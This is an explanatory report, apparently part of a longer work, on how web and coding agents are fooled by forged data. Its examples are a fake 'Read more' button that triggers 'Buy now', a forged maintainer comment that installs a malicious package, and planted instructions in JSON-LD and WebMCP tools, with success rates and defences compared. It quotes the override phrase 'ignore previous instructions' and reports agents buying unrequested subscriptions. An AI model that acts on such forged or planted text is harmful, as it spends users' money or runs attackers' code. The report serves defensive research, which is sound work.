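Choi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.2 forged records with different delimiters. Forgeries with escaped quotation marks, which a parser would have read correctly, succeeded in 41.8% of trials. Those with curly quotation marks, which JSON doesn't recognise as delimiters, succeeded in 43.3%, and those with dollar signs in 38.8%. The overall shape of the record mattered more than the delimiter. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of trials, while loose fields that didn't form a record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%.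 A filter that blocks a few dangerous characters is therefore unlikely to work, because the attacker can use others and keep the shape.

### How a review becomes a "Buy now" button

Suppose that a Larkfield customer with one-click ordering asks her agent to summarise the reviews of the Tarn K2 kettle. With an agent of the kind that the researchers attacked, a hostile review could lead to a purchase in five steps:

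1. The agent's page reader strips out the HTML tags and invisible content. It numbers the remaining elements in order, and the "Buy now" button becomes `ref_3`.
2. The reader keeps a private list that matches each number to the real element, and gives the model only the outline.
3. One review contains text in the style of the outline, describing a "Read more" button with the number of the "Buy now" button. The reviewer could predict the number because the reader always counts in the same order.
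4. The model takes this text for a real button. It needs the full reviews for its summary, so it requests a click on `ref_3`.
5. The agent's software looks up `ref_3` in its private list and clicks "Buy now".

The reviewer did not change the button or the list, and the review can be visible on the page. The site's own markup is correct here, unlike in the case of the swapped "Save" and "Cancel" labels, and the error arises only in the text that the model reads.

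This attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and the open-source Nanobrowser. Antigravity's outline also gave each element's position on the screen, which the researchers could forge too. Before clicking, Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click on the site but didn't name the button, so a user who expected some clicking had no reason to refuse.

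The software could have shown a better message using information it already had. Its private list points to the real element, so it could have shown "Click 'Buy now'?" It could also have compared that name with the intended "Read more" button and stopped when they differed. This check relies on accurate button names, which a large shop usually has a commercial reason to provide. Marking which parts of a page customers wrote would also help, provided that customers couldn't forge the marks in a review.

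### The forged maintainer

The same weakness affects names and titles. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults, anyone can comment on a public project. GitHub marks comments by the project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, and this mark works like a badge. A careful user can sensibly tell her coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix and ignore advice from strangers.

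In the test, an attacker posted a comment containing a fake second comment, which had a maintainer's name and role and a command to install a malicious package. GitHub's records correctly showed a single comment from a stranger. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all read the forged part as the maintainer's advice and ran the command. Without the forgery, the agents generally refused commands from untrusted users, so they were still applying that rule when they mistook the attacker's text for a maintainer's.

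All three asked for approval before running commands. Claude Code's request described the package as "suggested by maintainer", the claim the user needed to check. A user who relied on that description would probably have approved the request.

The researchers also forged a record of an agent's earlier actions. They submitted a malicious code change whose description contained a fake tool call and result showing a harmless change. The coding agents treated the fake result as code they had already fetched, so they reviewed the harmless version and merged the malicious one. Choi and colleagues suggest that a shopping agent could accept a forged price comparison in the same way, although they didn't test that.

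### Success rates across six models

To measure the weakness separately from any product, the researchers gave six models 157 short reading tasks, such as naming the author of the first comment or the identifier of a "Submit" button. Attack success rate here means the share of attacked trials in which the model answered with the attacker's data.

| Model | JSON records | Page outline | Page outline with random identifiers, guessed correctly |
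|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

Most models did worse on page outlines than on JSON, partly because web agents don't escape delimiters in page text, so forged text could match the real format exactly. The outlines were synthetic ones in Nanobrowser's format, and the models only had to answer a question about them, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that an agent on a real shopping site would press the wrong button every time. The models are also about a year old.

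### Why random identifiers helped

The attack failed against OpenAI's now-retired ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier such as `ref_4af2b1c9` while it was running, rather than numbering elements in order. A reviewer who writes days in advance can't know which identifier the "Buy now" button will get. If all eight characters are random hexadecimal digits, as the example suggests, a single guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right, and a review with a thousand guesses has about a one in 4.3 million chance.

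In the tests on page outlines, random identifiers cut the attack's success rate to zero for all six models when the attacker guessed them wrongly or didn't guess. The models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before.

But when the researchers gave the attacker the correct identifier, the attack worked again, and for four of the six models it worked better than with ordinary numbers. Its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. Perhaps the models treat a matching random code as stronger evidence than a matching small number. The identifiers protect an agent only while they are secret, so the agent has to keep them out of reach of the page's scripts and replace them often.

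The researchers tried the same idea on JSON by adding a random suffix to each field name and telling the model to trust only fields with that suffix. Attack success rates fell to 3.0% or less. Free text has no field names or identifiers to randomise, so this defence can't protect it.

### Other defences and their costs

Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents, all based on GPT-5.2. They added 108 agent data injection attacks to AgentDojo's simulated tasks and counted how many of 96 ordinary tasks each agent could complete when not under attack. Against the agent with no added defence, 53 of the 108 attacks succeeded. The same agent obeyed about two of the 935 planted instructions. Some of the gap may exist because data injection attacks are newer, whereas model developers have had years to train against planted instructions.

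| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | GPT-5.2's own training | 49.1% | Completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% | Detected none of the 108 attacks |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% | Flagged 14 attacks, only one for the right reason |
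| IsolateGPT | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside data | 40.7% | Forged data can still fill in the details of the plan |
| Random field names | The model trusts only fields with a secret suffix | 28.7% | Completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks |
| CaMeL without policies | A model with no tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% | That model passes on forged values |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% | A bug removed some of the origin labels |
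| Progent | Written policies limit what the agent may do | 22.2% | Completed 81.4%; needs detailed policies |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% | Completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks |

The defences near the top of the table check for commands or off-task behaviour, but a forged sender or button contains no command, and an agent that clicks "Read more" while summarising reviews appears to be doing its job. The 13 flags that AlignmentCheck raised for unrelated reasons could do harm by drawing a human reviewer's attention away from the forged data.

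Limiting the agent's actions works better, but someone has to decide the limits. A policy forbidding purchases when the user asked for a summary would have stopped the "Buy now" click. Writing policies for every task an agent might get is much harder, and the researchers know of no practical way to generate detailed ones automatically with high accuracy.

Strict CaMeL stopped all the attacks by controlling how values from outsiders could affect the agent's actions. It completed only about 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent completed 83. A bank might accept that failure rate for payments, but few people would keep a shopping assistant that failed at nearly two-thirds of its tasks.

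Random field names stopped 22 of the 53 attacks and caused only three of the 96 tasks to fail. Many of the remaining attacks added an item to a list, such as a false transaction in an account history. If the user asked for a total, the agent included the added item even though it lacked the secret suffix. On Larkfield, a reviewer could mislead an agent that counts satisfied customers by writing one review that looks like six, without having to guess any identifier.

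The researchers tested a further defence, sanitisation, on the models alone. It strips untrusted text of every character that could pass for a delimiter. Attack success rates fell to between 0% and 3.0% on JSON and between 0% and 26.7% on page outlines. But web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content also need those characters, and accuracy on ordinary questions about page outlines fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

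### The vendors' responses

Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared in July 2026. Choi, the paper's first author, writes in a post about the fake review that the attack on Claude's Chrome extension still works with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, but a better model wouldn't change the predictable numbering or the vague permission message.

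No vendor is publicly known to have fixed the weakness since July, although one could have done so without announcing it, and that would be hard to tell from outside. The IT company FPT IS says in its notice *Agent Data Injection* that the attack has no CVE, the public catalogue number security teams use to track a flaw until it is patched. The researchers present it as a weakness in how agents are built, which no single patch would remove.

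### Planted text on real websites

So far there is more evidence of people trying to plant text for agents than of agents obeying it. The attempts may still be rare. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found only 30 attempts in the headers of 217 million web responses. Most detailed accounts come from security companies, which have a reason to stress the danger because they sell protection against it.

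In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page designed to get past an AI advert reviewer. The page offered "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes 24 injection attempts in the page's code, all meant to get the advert approved. Some of the injected text said a compliance team had already checked it.

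The attacker hid the attempts in different ways and numbered some of them as "layers". Some text had a font size of zero, some was transparent or off the edge of the screen, and some was white on white. Other versions were in attributes, in an image file or in several languages. A script unpacked one version only after a delay, when a quick security scan might have finished. Each way of reading a page drops some of these versions, but there were so many that the attacker didn't need to know how the ad checker read the page.

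One version resembles agent data injection and predates Choi and colleagues' paper by seven months. As well as asking for approval, the attacker tried to forge the outcome of the check. The text used punctuation to close the record that the ad checker was supposedly reading, then added a field with an approved result.

Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. It also found a fake betting site with a visible footer telling AI systems that the site was the official one, and a script that tried to make agents buy a subscription. Unit 42's article includes a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. An agent that follows no instructions from web pages will ignore this notice too, which is harmless because it will also ignore the commands.

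Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two more campaigns and tests them on models. In one, the attacker set up false documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to rank high in searches. An agent looking for help with a programming error would read that it had to buy a $3 licence key. The claim appeared in off-screen text and again in the page's JSON-LD, as a product offer with a payment link. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key. The page showed the same payment options to human visitors, and the attacker had ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites.

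Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts, so those payments probably came from something else. Zscaler suspects that agents give more weight to structured data, such as the JSON-LD offer, than to ordinary text. Its test can't confirm this, because the page made the same claim in both.

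The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address ending in ".auction". The page's JSON-LD listed the real debank.com as the publisher. Hidden text described the fake site as the verified and authoritative address. It also contained a request to rank the site first in search answers and an instruction for models not to mention the word "auction".

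Zscaler asked 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake page when it was the only source provided, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources that didn't include the official site. When Zscaler included the official site, none of the models accepted the fake one. The question itself may have made the models more cautious, so an agent that a user simply asks to open DeBank might do worse.

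## Schema.org data, page metadata and tools that sites declare for agents

The fake $3 offer that Zscaler found in a page's JSON-LD used schema.org, a vocabulary that major search engines launched in 2011. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* that over 40% of web pages use it. A false record is therefore easy to write and looks like millions of genuine ones, but it can affect an agent only if the agent receives and uses it.

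### What a product record contains

Slightly shortened, Larkfield's record for the kettle might look like this:

```
{"@type": "Product",
 "name": "Tarn K2 kettle",
 "aggregateRating": {"ratingValue": "4.6", "reviewCount": "212"},
 "offers": {
   "price": "34.00", "priceCurrency": "GBP",
   "availability": "InStock",
   "seller": {"name": "Tarn Home"}}}
```

Every value in this data is the site's own claim. Software can reject a record with a missing bracket, but it will accept a rating of 4.6 or 3.1 regardless of which is true. False values are easier to catch in some fields than in others.

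| Field | Who supplies the value on Larkfield | What could expose a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tarn Home | The kettle that arrives |
| Price and currency | Tarn Home | The total at the checkout |
| Availability | Tarn Home | An attempt to order |
| Rating and number of reviews | Larkfield, from customers' reviews | Larkfield's review records |
| Seller | Larkfield, from the seller's account | Larkfield's account records |

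A false price is the least dangerous because the checkout shows the real price before the user pays, whereas no later step in the purchase exposes a false rating. Tarn Home supplies all five values on its own website and also keeps the records.

A site's owner also writes its page metadata. The `<meta>` elements at the top of a page's HTML hold a short description for search engines and often a set of OpenGraph tags, which messaging apps and social networks use to build the preview of a shared link. An agent that reads only the preview has nothing to compare it with.

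### Which routes carry the record

JSON-LD can reach an agent through a search index. The search engine visits pages in advance, extracts their records and answers the agent's query from its own copy. The agent may then get a rating without opening the page. The search engine can also filter out bad records before answering, using rules that the next section covers.

A shopping feed carries similar fields, but the merchant sends them separately, so the values in the feed and on the page can differ. An agent that receives raw HTML gets the JSON-LD block exactly as the site wrote it. An agent that writes its own code to operate the browser can also read the block, with one line of code.

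Agents that rely on the accessibility tree, screenshots or most text extractors won't see a false rating in the JSON-LD, but they may see the rating if the page also displays it.

### Whether agents benefit from structured data

*Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested the search-index route with agents that looked for datasets instead of products. One agent used ordinary Google Search, and the other used Google Dataset Search, an index of 90 million schema.org records. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could return up to three results for each of 58 queries, such as "air quality baltimore". Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results, and two of the researchers graded 11% of them by hand as a check.

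The agent with the schema.org index had 65.7% higher precision, meaning that a larger share of its results was relevant, usable data. The agent with ordinary search answered 40% more of the questions. However, 20.1% of its results were articles or reports that discussed data, and 8.5% were portals where the user would have to search again.

This experiment compares two search services, so it can't isolate the effect of the markup. Google had already removed about 80% of the pages with dataset markup because the markup was invalid or misused. A shopping agent that opens an unfamiliar page gets the markup without that filter. Some of the grading also favoured the index. One reported gain was 44.9% higher precision for pages rich in metadata, but a page needs metadata to enter the index.

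Volpini and colleagues isolated the effect of JSON-LD better. They wrote 349 questions about 158 subjects from four websites, including an outdoor gear shop, and prepared several versions of each page. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from ten retrieved pages in the simpler set-up, while an agent could search repeatedly and follow links in the other. A different Gemini model scored the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

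| Version of the pages | Answer from one search | Agent that searches and follows links |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| The same with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Rewritten for agents | 4.69 | 4.70 |

JSON-LD improved the single-search answers by 0.27 points, although the paper elsewhere gives the gain as 0.17. The effect is small by either figure, and almost zero for the agent. The rewritten pages contained JSON-LD too, along with a plain-language summary of the same data, visible links to related pages and instructions for AI readers. Most of the rewritten pages' improvement therefore seems to come from putting the facts where a model would read them anyway.

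The study favours the rewritten pages in two ways. The researchers work for WordLift, which sells structured-data services, and they took the correct answers from the same data they used to build the pages. They acknowledge that a page could score well just because its wording closely matched this data. Anyone who copies the format also faces the problem that a cautious agent will ignore its instructions for AI readers.

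In Elnaffar and Rashidi's shop experiment, clearer data seemed to help agents most when they had to extract or compare product details. The plain shop kept its product data inside JavaScript, while the enriched shop also offered it as JSON-LD and in separate JSON files. With the enriched shop, agents' success rate rose from 23.3% to 100% for extracting product details and from 16.7% to 93.3% for comparing products. On an easy question about store policies, it rose only from 73.3% to 80%, which could be chance. The enriched shop also had other changes, such as better labels, that could account for much of the improvement.

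Volpini and colleagues report that AI answers improved by 29.6% with rewritten pages, but their averages give a gain of about 7% for JSON-LD alone. Search marketers could easily attribute the larger gain to structured data. The paper also cites earlier work by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which adding citations, statistics and authoritative wording to a page raised its visibility in AI search by up to 40%. Those changes didn't involve markup, and a more visible page isn't necessarily more accurate.

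None of these three experiments gave an agent a false record or measured whether a higher rating in the JSON-LD makes an agent choose a product. A direct test would keep the visible page fixed, change only `ratingValue`, and count how often the agent picks the kettle. Zscaler's suspicion that agents give structured data extra weight is plausible but needs such a test.

### What agents noticed in advertisements

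*Machine-Readable Ads* has better evidence on which hidden text reaches an agent. The researchers copied an Austrian news site, filled it with adverts and gave ten tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 300 runs in total. The agents never clicked the side banners, which were linked images, even when the image showed a button.

The researchers then added banner descriptions that human visitors couldn't see and ran each version ten times per model. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent clicked a side banner.

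| Where the description was | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented attribute, `data-llm-description` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `aria-label` or `aria-description` | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Text off the edge of the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The invented attribute got no clicks, even though its name contained "llm". The agents' software probably didn't pass it to the models. Ordinary text placed off the screen worked almost every time, because software that reads the DOM treats it like any other page text. With ten runs per model, a true click rate of up to about 26% could still produce no clicks, and the models date from before mid-2025. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that agents read a field just because it was designed for them.

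In another task, the user asked the agent to find a competition and enter it. An advert on the site offered a chance to win a trip, but only to people who bought a subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought one in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. The prompt included card details, which an agent could reasonably take as permission to pay, but the user had never mentioned a subscription and the agents didn't ask before buying one.

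### Planted instructions in 1.2 billion pages

These experiments used pages that researchers had prepared. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for evidence on the open web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. That half held 1.2 billion URLs from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers.

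The search produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, checked them by hand and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl alone had 9,676 such pages, about eight in every million. About two-thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

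| Where the text was | Injections |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page | 7,887 |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Page metadata | 221 |

About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never render. Most of those in ordinary HTML elements were also hidden. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 of these hidden by styling or layout and 236 visible. Most of the others had disappeared since the crawl.

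Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 attempts in Common Crawl's headers alone, far more than Andrews's 30 in 217 million responses. The two searches may have counted differently, since a site's owner can add a header to every page with a single setting.

Of the 1,996 injections in structured data, 1,716 were in JSON objects, mostly JSON-LD, and the rest were in XML files. They came from 1,611 pages on only 76 hosts. An outsider could also get text into a JSON-LD block without access to the site's code. If Larkfield automatically copies each seller's description into its JSON-LD, a line Tarn Home plants in its description will appear there too.

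Site operators wrote 78.4% of the injections, often to keep AI companies from collecting their content. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.4%. The most common purpose, with 8,894 cases, was to disrupt the AI system, for example by making it return random numbers. In 4,093 cases the purpose was to protect data, and in 3,096 it was to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521 were meant to improve how an AI system would present a product, person or source, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some cases had several purposes.

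One text appeared 541 times, all on a single host. It begins with an order to disregard previous instructions, describes its page as "the authoritative source of information" on the topic, and ends with requests to trust no other source and to cite the page. Without the order and the requests, only a false or boastful claim would remain, and the search would probably have missed it.

The study used a keyword search, which finds planted instructions but not false facts, so it does not estimate how often structured data is false. The search also misses most injections in other languages, disguised text and pages that a site shows only to agents, so its count of planted instructions is a minimum.

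The same limit affects a main finding, that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task directly. Many of the search phrases were commands of that kind, so the search was bound to find them. Subtler persuasion may be common too. Attacks may also have increased since the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

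### How often models obeyed

The researchers then took 100 different injections and the pages around them, presented each page in four forms and asked 13 models to summarise each form. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Form of the page | Obeyed the planted instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page, made with Playwright | 1.1% | 3.5% |
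| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text. The two models with private weights, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injections in five of 800 trials between them. They also pointed out the injections most often, in about a quarter of trials. In six trials across all the models, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

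Khodayari and colleagues think that structure helps because a model can tell from the markup that a sentence was in a comment or a hidden element, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. Many HTML and raw pages were also too long for some models, which lowered the rates for those formats. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below plain text. This correction is too small, because the small models, which obeyed most often, also failed most often.

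The rate for plain text may also be too low. A text extractor drops headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that form, and the rate among those that did would be higher.

This supports giving agents the structure of a page, at least as a defence against planted instructions. However, the trials involved only summaries. An agent with a payment tool might obey such instructions more or less often, and a single mistake could cost its user money.

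### Tools that a site describes in its own words

JSON-LD describes what is on a page. WebMCP, the proposal that Apple's Safari team opposed in June 2026, lets a site describe what an agent can do there. A page offers some of its own functions as "tools", each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. In simplified code, Larkfield might offer its customer reviews like this:

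```
registerTool({
  name: "get_reviews",
  description: "Returns customer reviews of a product.",
  input: {product: "text"},
  readOnlyHint: true,
  untrustedContentHint: true,
  execute: fetchReviews
})
```

The unofficial guide *WebMCP* explains how such a tool works:

1. The page registers the tool with the browser.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
3. The agent chooses one and supplies the inputs, such as the name of the kettle.
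4. The browser runs the page's function, with the user still logged in, and the agent reads the result.

Chrome for Developers (2026) presents calling a site's declared tools as more reliable than clicking, because the site states what each function is for, so the agent doesn't have to guess. That is true if the site describes its functions accurately, but the browser does not check this, so a tool called `preview_order` could place the order. ARIA labels are also unchecked, but they usually belong to a visible button whose text the agent can compare with the label, whereas a tool may not have any counterpart on the screen.

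WebMCP is still a draft. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification, which has editors from Microsoft and Google, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. Under W3C's usual process, a different kind of group would have to take it over before it could become a standard. Minutes of the group's August meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), record that the web architecture and privacy reviewers had not yet given their verdicts and that a description of the security threats was still a draft.

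Even so, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by August, according to Southern (2026) in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports that it works in ChatGPT's built-in browser and in a public trial in Chrome that runs through version 156. She also lists several functions that the group developing it renamed, moved or removed within a few months, so sites that adopt it now may have to rewrite their tools.

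### Hostile descriptions and hostile results

In a November presentation, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Microsoft employee Huang (2025) pointed out that an attacker could plant instructions in a tool's description, which the site controls, or in the tool's result, which may contain text from outsiders even if the site is honest.

A tool description can be hostile without resembling an attack. gramli's *WebMCP Attack Lab* uses a mock electronics shop with ten tools for searching, filling a basket and paying. Some of the tool descriptions are written to persuade the agent to spend more than the user's budget. A customer who hears a sales pitch from a shop assistant knows that the assistant works for the shop, but an agent reads the pitch where it expects technical documentation.

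The output of a tool that works as described can be just as dangerous. Suppose a user asks her agent what buyers think of the kettle, and the agent calls `get_reviews`. Larkfield's function correctly returns the reviews, but one of them contains an instruction to order the deluxe model. The agent has now received a stranger's text through a tool it had good reason to trust. The reviewer could also try agent data injection by imitating the format of the tool's output.

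The `untrustedContentHint` in the example is meant for this case. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to add it to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources. The hint applies to everything the tool returns, so if Larkfield's tool returned its own average rating along with the reviews, the agent would get the same warning about both. Larkfield could avoid this by offering the rating through a separate tool.

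Such hints help when the site is honest and only its users are hostile. A dishonest site can leave out the warning, or mark a tool that spends money as read-only. Chrome for Developers (2026) separately advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly state otherwise. An agent that followed this advice would rely on a dishonest site to indicate when to ask the user for confirmation. Asking before every payment, whatever the hint, would be safer.

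The browser-automation tool agent-browser is stricter and treats every name, description, hint and result from a page as untrusted. It puts a code that the page can't predict before and after the page's text, much like the random identifiers that worked against forged buttons. Its documentation warns that these markers show where text came from but don't stop prompt injection.

For risky content, Chrome for Developers similarly suggests converting a tool's output into Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A reviewer can't forge the end of a record inside that string, but the encoding makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the reviews to summarise them, and then it will read whatever the reviewer wrote about the kettle.

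## How search engines dealt with false metadata

WebMCP tool descriptions and JSON-LD ratings are both metadata that a site uses to describe itself. Search engines began relying on such metadata in the 1990s, and site owners soon began to abuse it. Search companies responded by ignoring a signal, requiring it to match what visitors see, restricting who could use it, or punishing sites that misused it.

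### Doctorow's case against self-description

In his essay *Metacrap*, Cory Doctorow (2001) imagined washing-machine suppliers agreeing on a shared vocabulary for capacity, energy use and price, and publishing their stock in it so that a shopper's software could search all of them at once. He called this a pipe dream and gave seven reasons.

His first reason was that people lie, because suppliers compete for money and attention. People are also lazy, and leave titles blank. They are careless even when accuracy would pay: he found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", which buyers who spelled the name correctly would have missed. They also judge themselves poorly. The ratings company Nielsen found that families' viewing diaries listed worthier programmes than their set-top boxes recorded. His other three reasons would apply even to honest and careful people. Makers of efficient washing machines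 would want a scheme for describing the machines to put energy use first, while makers of flashy ones would want it to start with colour. Any shared measure favours the products that score well on it. Finally, reasonable people describe the same thing differently.

Schema.org is close to the scheme that Doctorow dismissed, yet it is now common across the web. He overestimated site owners' laziness, since they added metadata once search engines rewarded it. The same reward also gave them a reason to add false metadata.

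Doctorow still thought metadata useful for rough assumptions, but he put more trust in evidence that people had not created to get their pages found. One example was the links between pages, which Google counted to judge a page's reputation. Spammers then began manipulating links too. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes "spam farms", groups of pages that exist to link to the one their owner wants to promote. Unlike a false description, a farm costs its owner money for domain names and hosting.

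### Ignoring the keywords tag

The keywords meta tag is a line in a page's HTML where the author lists the page's topics. Browsers don't display it. According to ClickZ's 2002 article *Death of a Meta Tag*, Infoseek and AltaVista began using the tag in early 1996, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major search engines supported it.

Abuse paid because of the way search engines scored text. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the basic formula, which engines used in various forms:

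```
score(page, query) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)    for each query word t found on the page
```

TF is the share of the words in a field, such as the title or the keywords tag, that are the word t. In their example, IDF is the number of pages in the collection divided by the number that contain t, so rare words count for more. If one page in ten contains "kettle", the word's IDF is 10. If one of the ten keywords in Tarn Home's tag is "kettle", the tag scores TF × IDF = 0.1 × 10 = 1 in a search for that word. If six of the ten are "kettle", it scores 6. Tarn Home could also list hundreds of unrelated words and score a little on hundreds of searches.

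*Keyword Spamming* (Stanley, 1997) described the results. Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members had recently died in a mass suicide, had repeated terms such as "ufo" and "space alien" six times each in its tag and put many more in black text on a black background. Other sites listed unrelated sexual terms because many people searched for them. Some search engines began to ignore words that appeared more than six or seven times in a row. Page authors got around this by alternating words, as in "London hotels London hotels".

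Lycos dropped the meta keywords tag in 1998. AltaVista did the same in July 2002, blaming repetition and spam. Google (2009) confirmed in September of that year that the tag had no effect on its web rankings, because site owners had so often filled it with irrelevant words that visitors never saw. Two weeks later, Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009) reported that Yahoo had also stopped using it.

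Honest sites lost little when search engines ignored these tags, because the engines could also determine a page's topic from its text. Stanley, who worked in a university library, considered the tags extremely useful when authors used them properly, but ClickZ welcomed the change because site owners could stop worrying about commas and repetitions. An agent may lose more by ignoring a label. If a button shows only "×", its ARIA label may be the only text that describes what the button does.

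Google sometimes shows a page's description meta tag under its search result but doesn't use it for ranking, so a false description can attract clicks without raising the page's position.

### Requiring markup to match the visible page

Structured data gave site owners a new reason to exaggerate, because Google uses it to produce rich results, formerly called rich snippets, which add details such as star ratings, prices or cooking times to a search result. In its introduction to structured data, Google reports that Rotten Tomatoes measured a 25% higher click-through rate on pages with the markup, and that Nestlé measured an 82% higher rate on pages that appeared as rich results. Google picked these cases to encourage adoption, and the pages with markup may have been more popular anyway. Even a much smaller gain would tempt some shops to invent a rating.

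Google published its first general guidelines for rich snippets in October 2012. Lubin and Far (2012) said in *Rich snippets guidelines* that Google's algorithms were more likely to use markup that was accurate, current and easy for visitors to find on the page, and more likely to ignore markup that was misleading. For example, reviews on a product page had to be about that product, not the shop.

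Google's *General structured data guidelines* still contain the visible-content rule. If the JSON-LD describes a performer, the page must describe the same performer. Visitors can then see any false description, although the rule doesn't establish that a description is true. Under the rule, Tarn Home can't put a rating of 4.9 in its JSON-LD while its page shows 3.1. It has to show customers the 4.9 too, and some of them may know it's false and complain.

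The rule also excludes some true information, because Google tells site owners not to mark up anything that visitors can't see, "even if the information is accurate". A shop that wants to mark up a kettle's technical details therefore has to display them on the page. Google says its quality rules are hard to test automatically, so markup that passes every technical test may still break them.

### Punishing false markup

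In 2014, Schwartz reported in *Google's Latest Manual Action Penalty* that Google had a new penalty for "spammy structured markup". A manual action is a penalty that Google imposes after a human reviewer has looked at a site. In the notice, Google accused the site's owner of marking up invisible, irrelevant or misleading content, or of other manipulation. Google had recently stopped showing 15% of rich snippets and raised the standard that sites had to meet.

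Google's penalty for misusing rich snippets was mild. When Search Engine Roundtable (2015) asked whether it lowered a site's ranking, Google's John Mueller said that it only switched off the site's rich snippets until Google could trust them again. He explained that rich snippets didn't raise a site's ranking, so it made little sense to lower the ranking of a site that misused them. Google's guidelines still limit the penalty to the loss of rich snippets.

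Suppose that Tarn Home's own website gets 1,000 visits a month from Google, that false stars add 25%, and that Google takes six months to notice. Tarn Home gains 1,500 visits and then goes back to 1,000 a month, which is no worse than if it had never used the markup. The penalty deters only sites that have honest rich results to lose, such as a large shop with thousands of genuine ratings, so it does not deter a scammer with a new website.

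Google can increase the loss by switching off structured data across a whole site. Naumann (2017) threatened this in *A reminder about event markup* after users complained that coupons were appearing among the events in search results. Coupon publishers had labelled their offers as events. The type was false, but every other detail in such a record, including the shop and the expiry date, could be true and visible on the page. A program that compared those details with the page would have found nothing wrong.

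Google's *Manual Actions report* also lists penalties for some mistakes an honest developer could make, such as leaving job markup on an expired advert or marking up a company as a product. The owner has to fix every affected page before asking for a review, and the review can take days or weeks.

### Restricting who may use a signal

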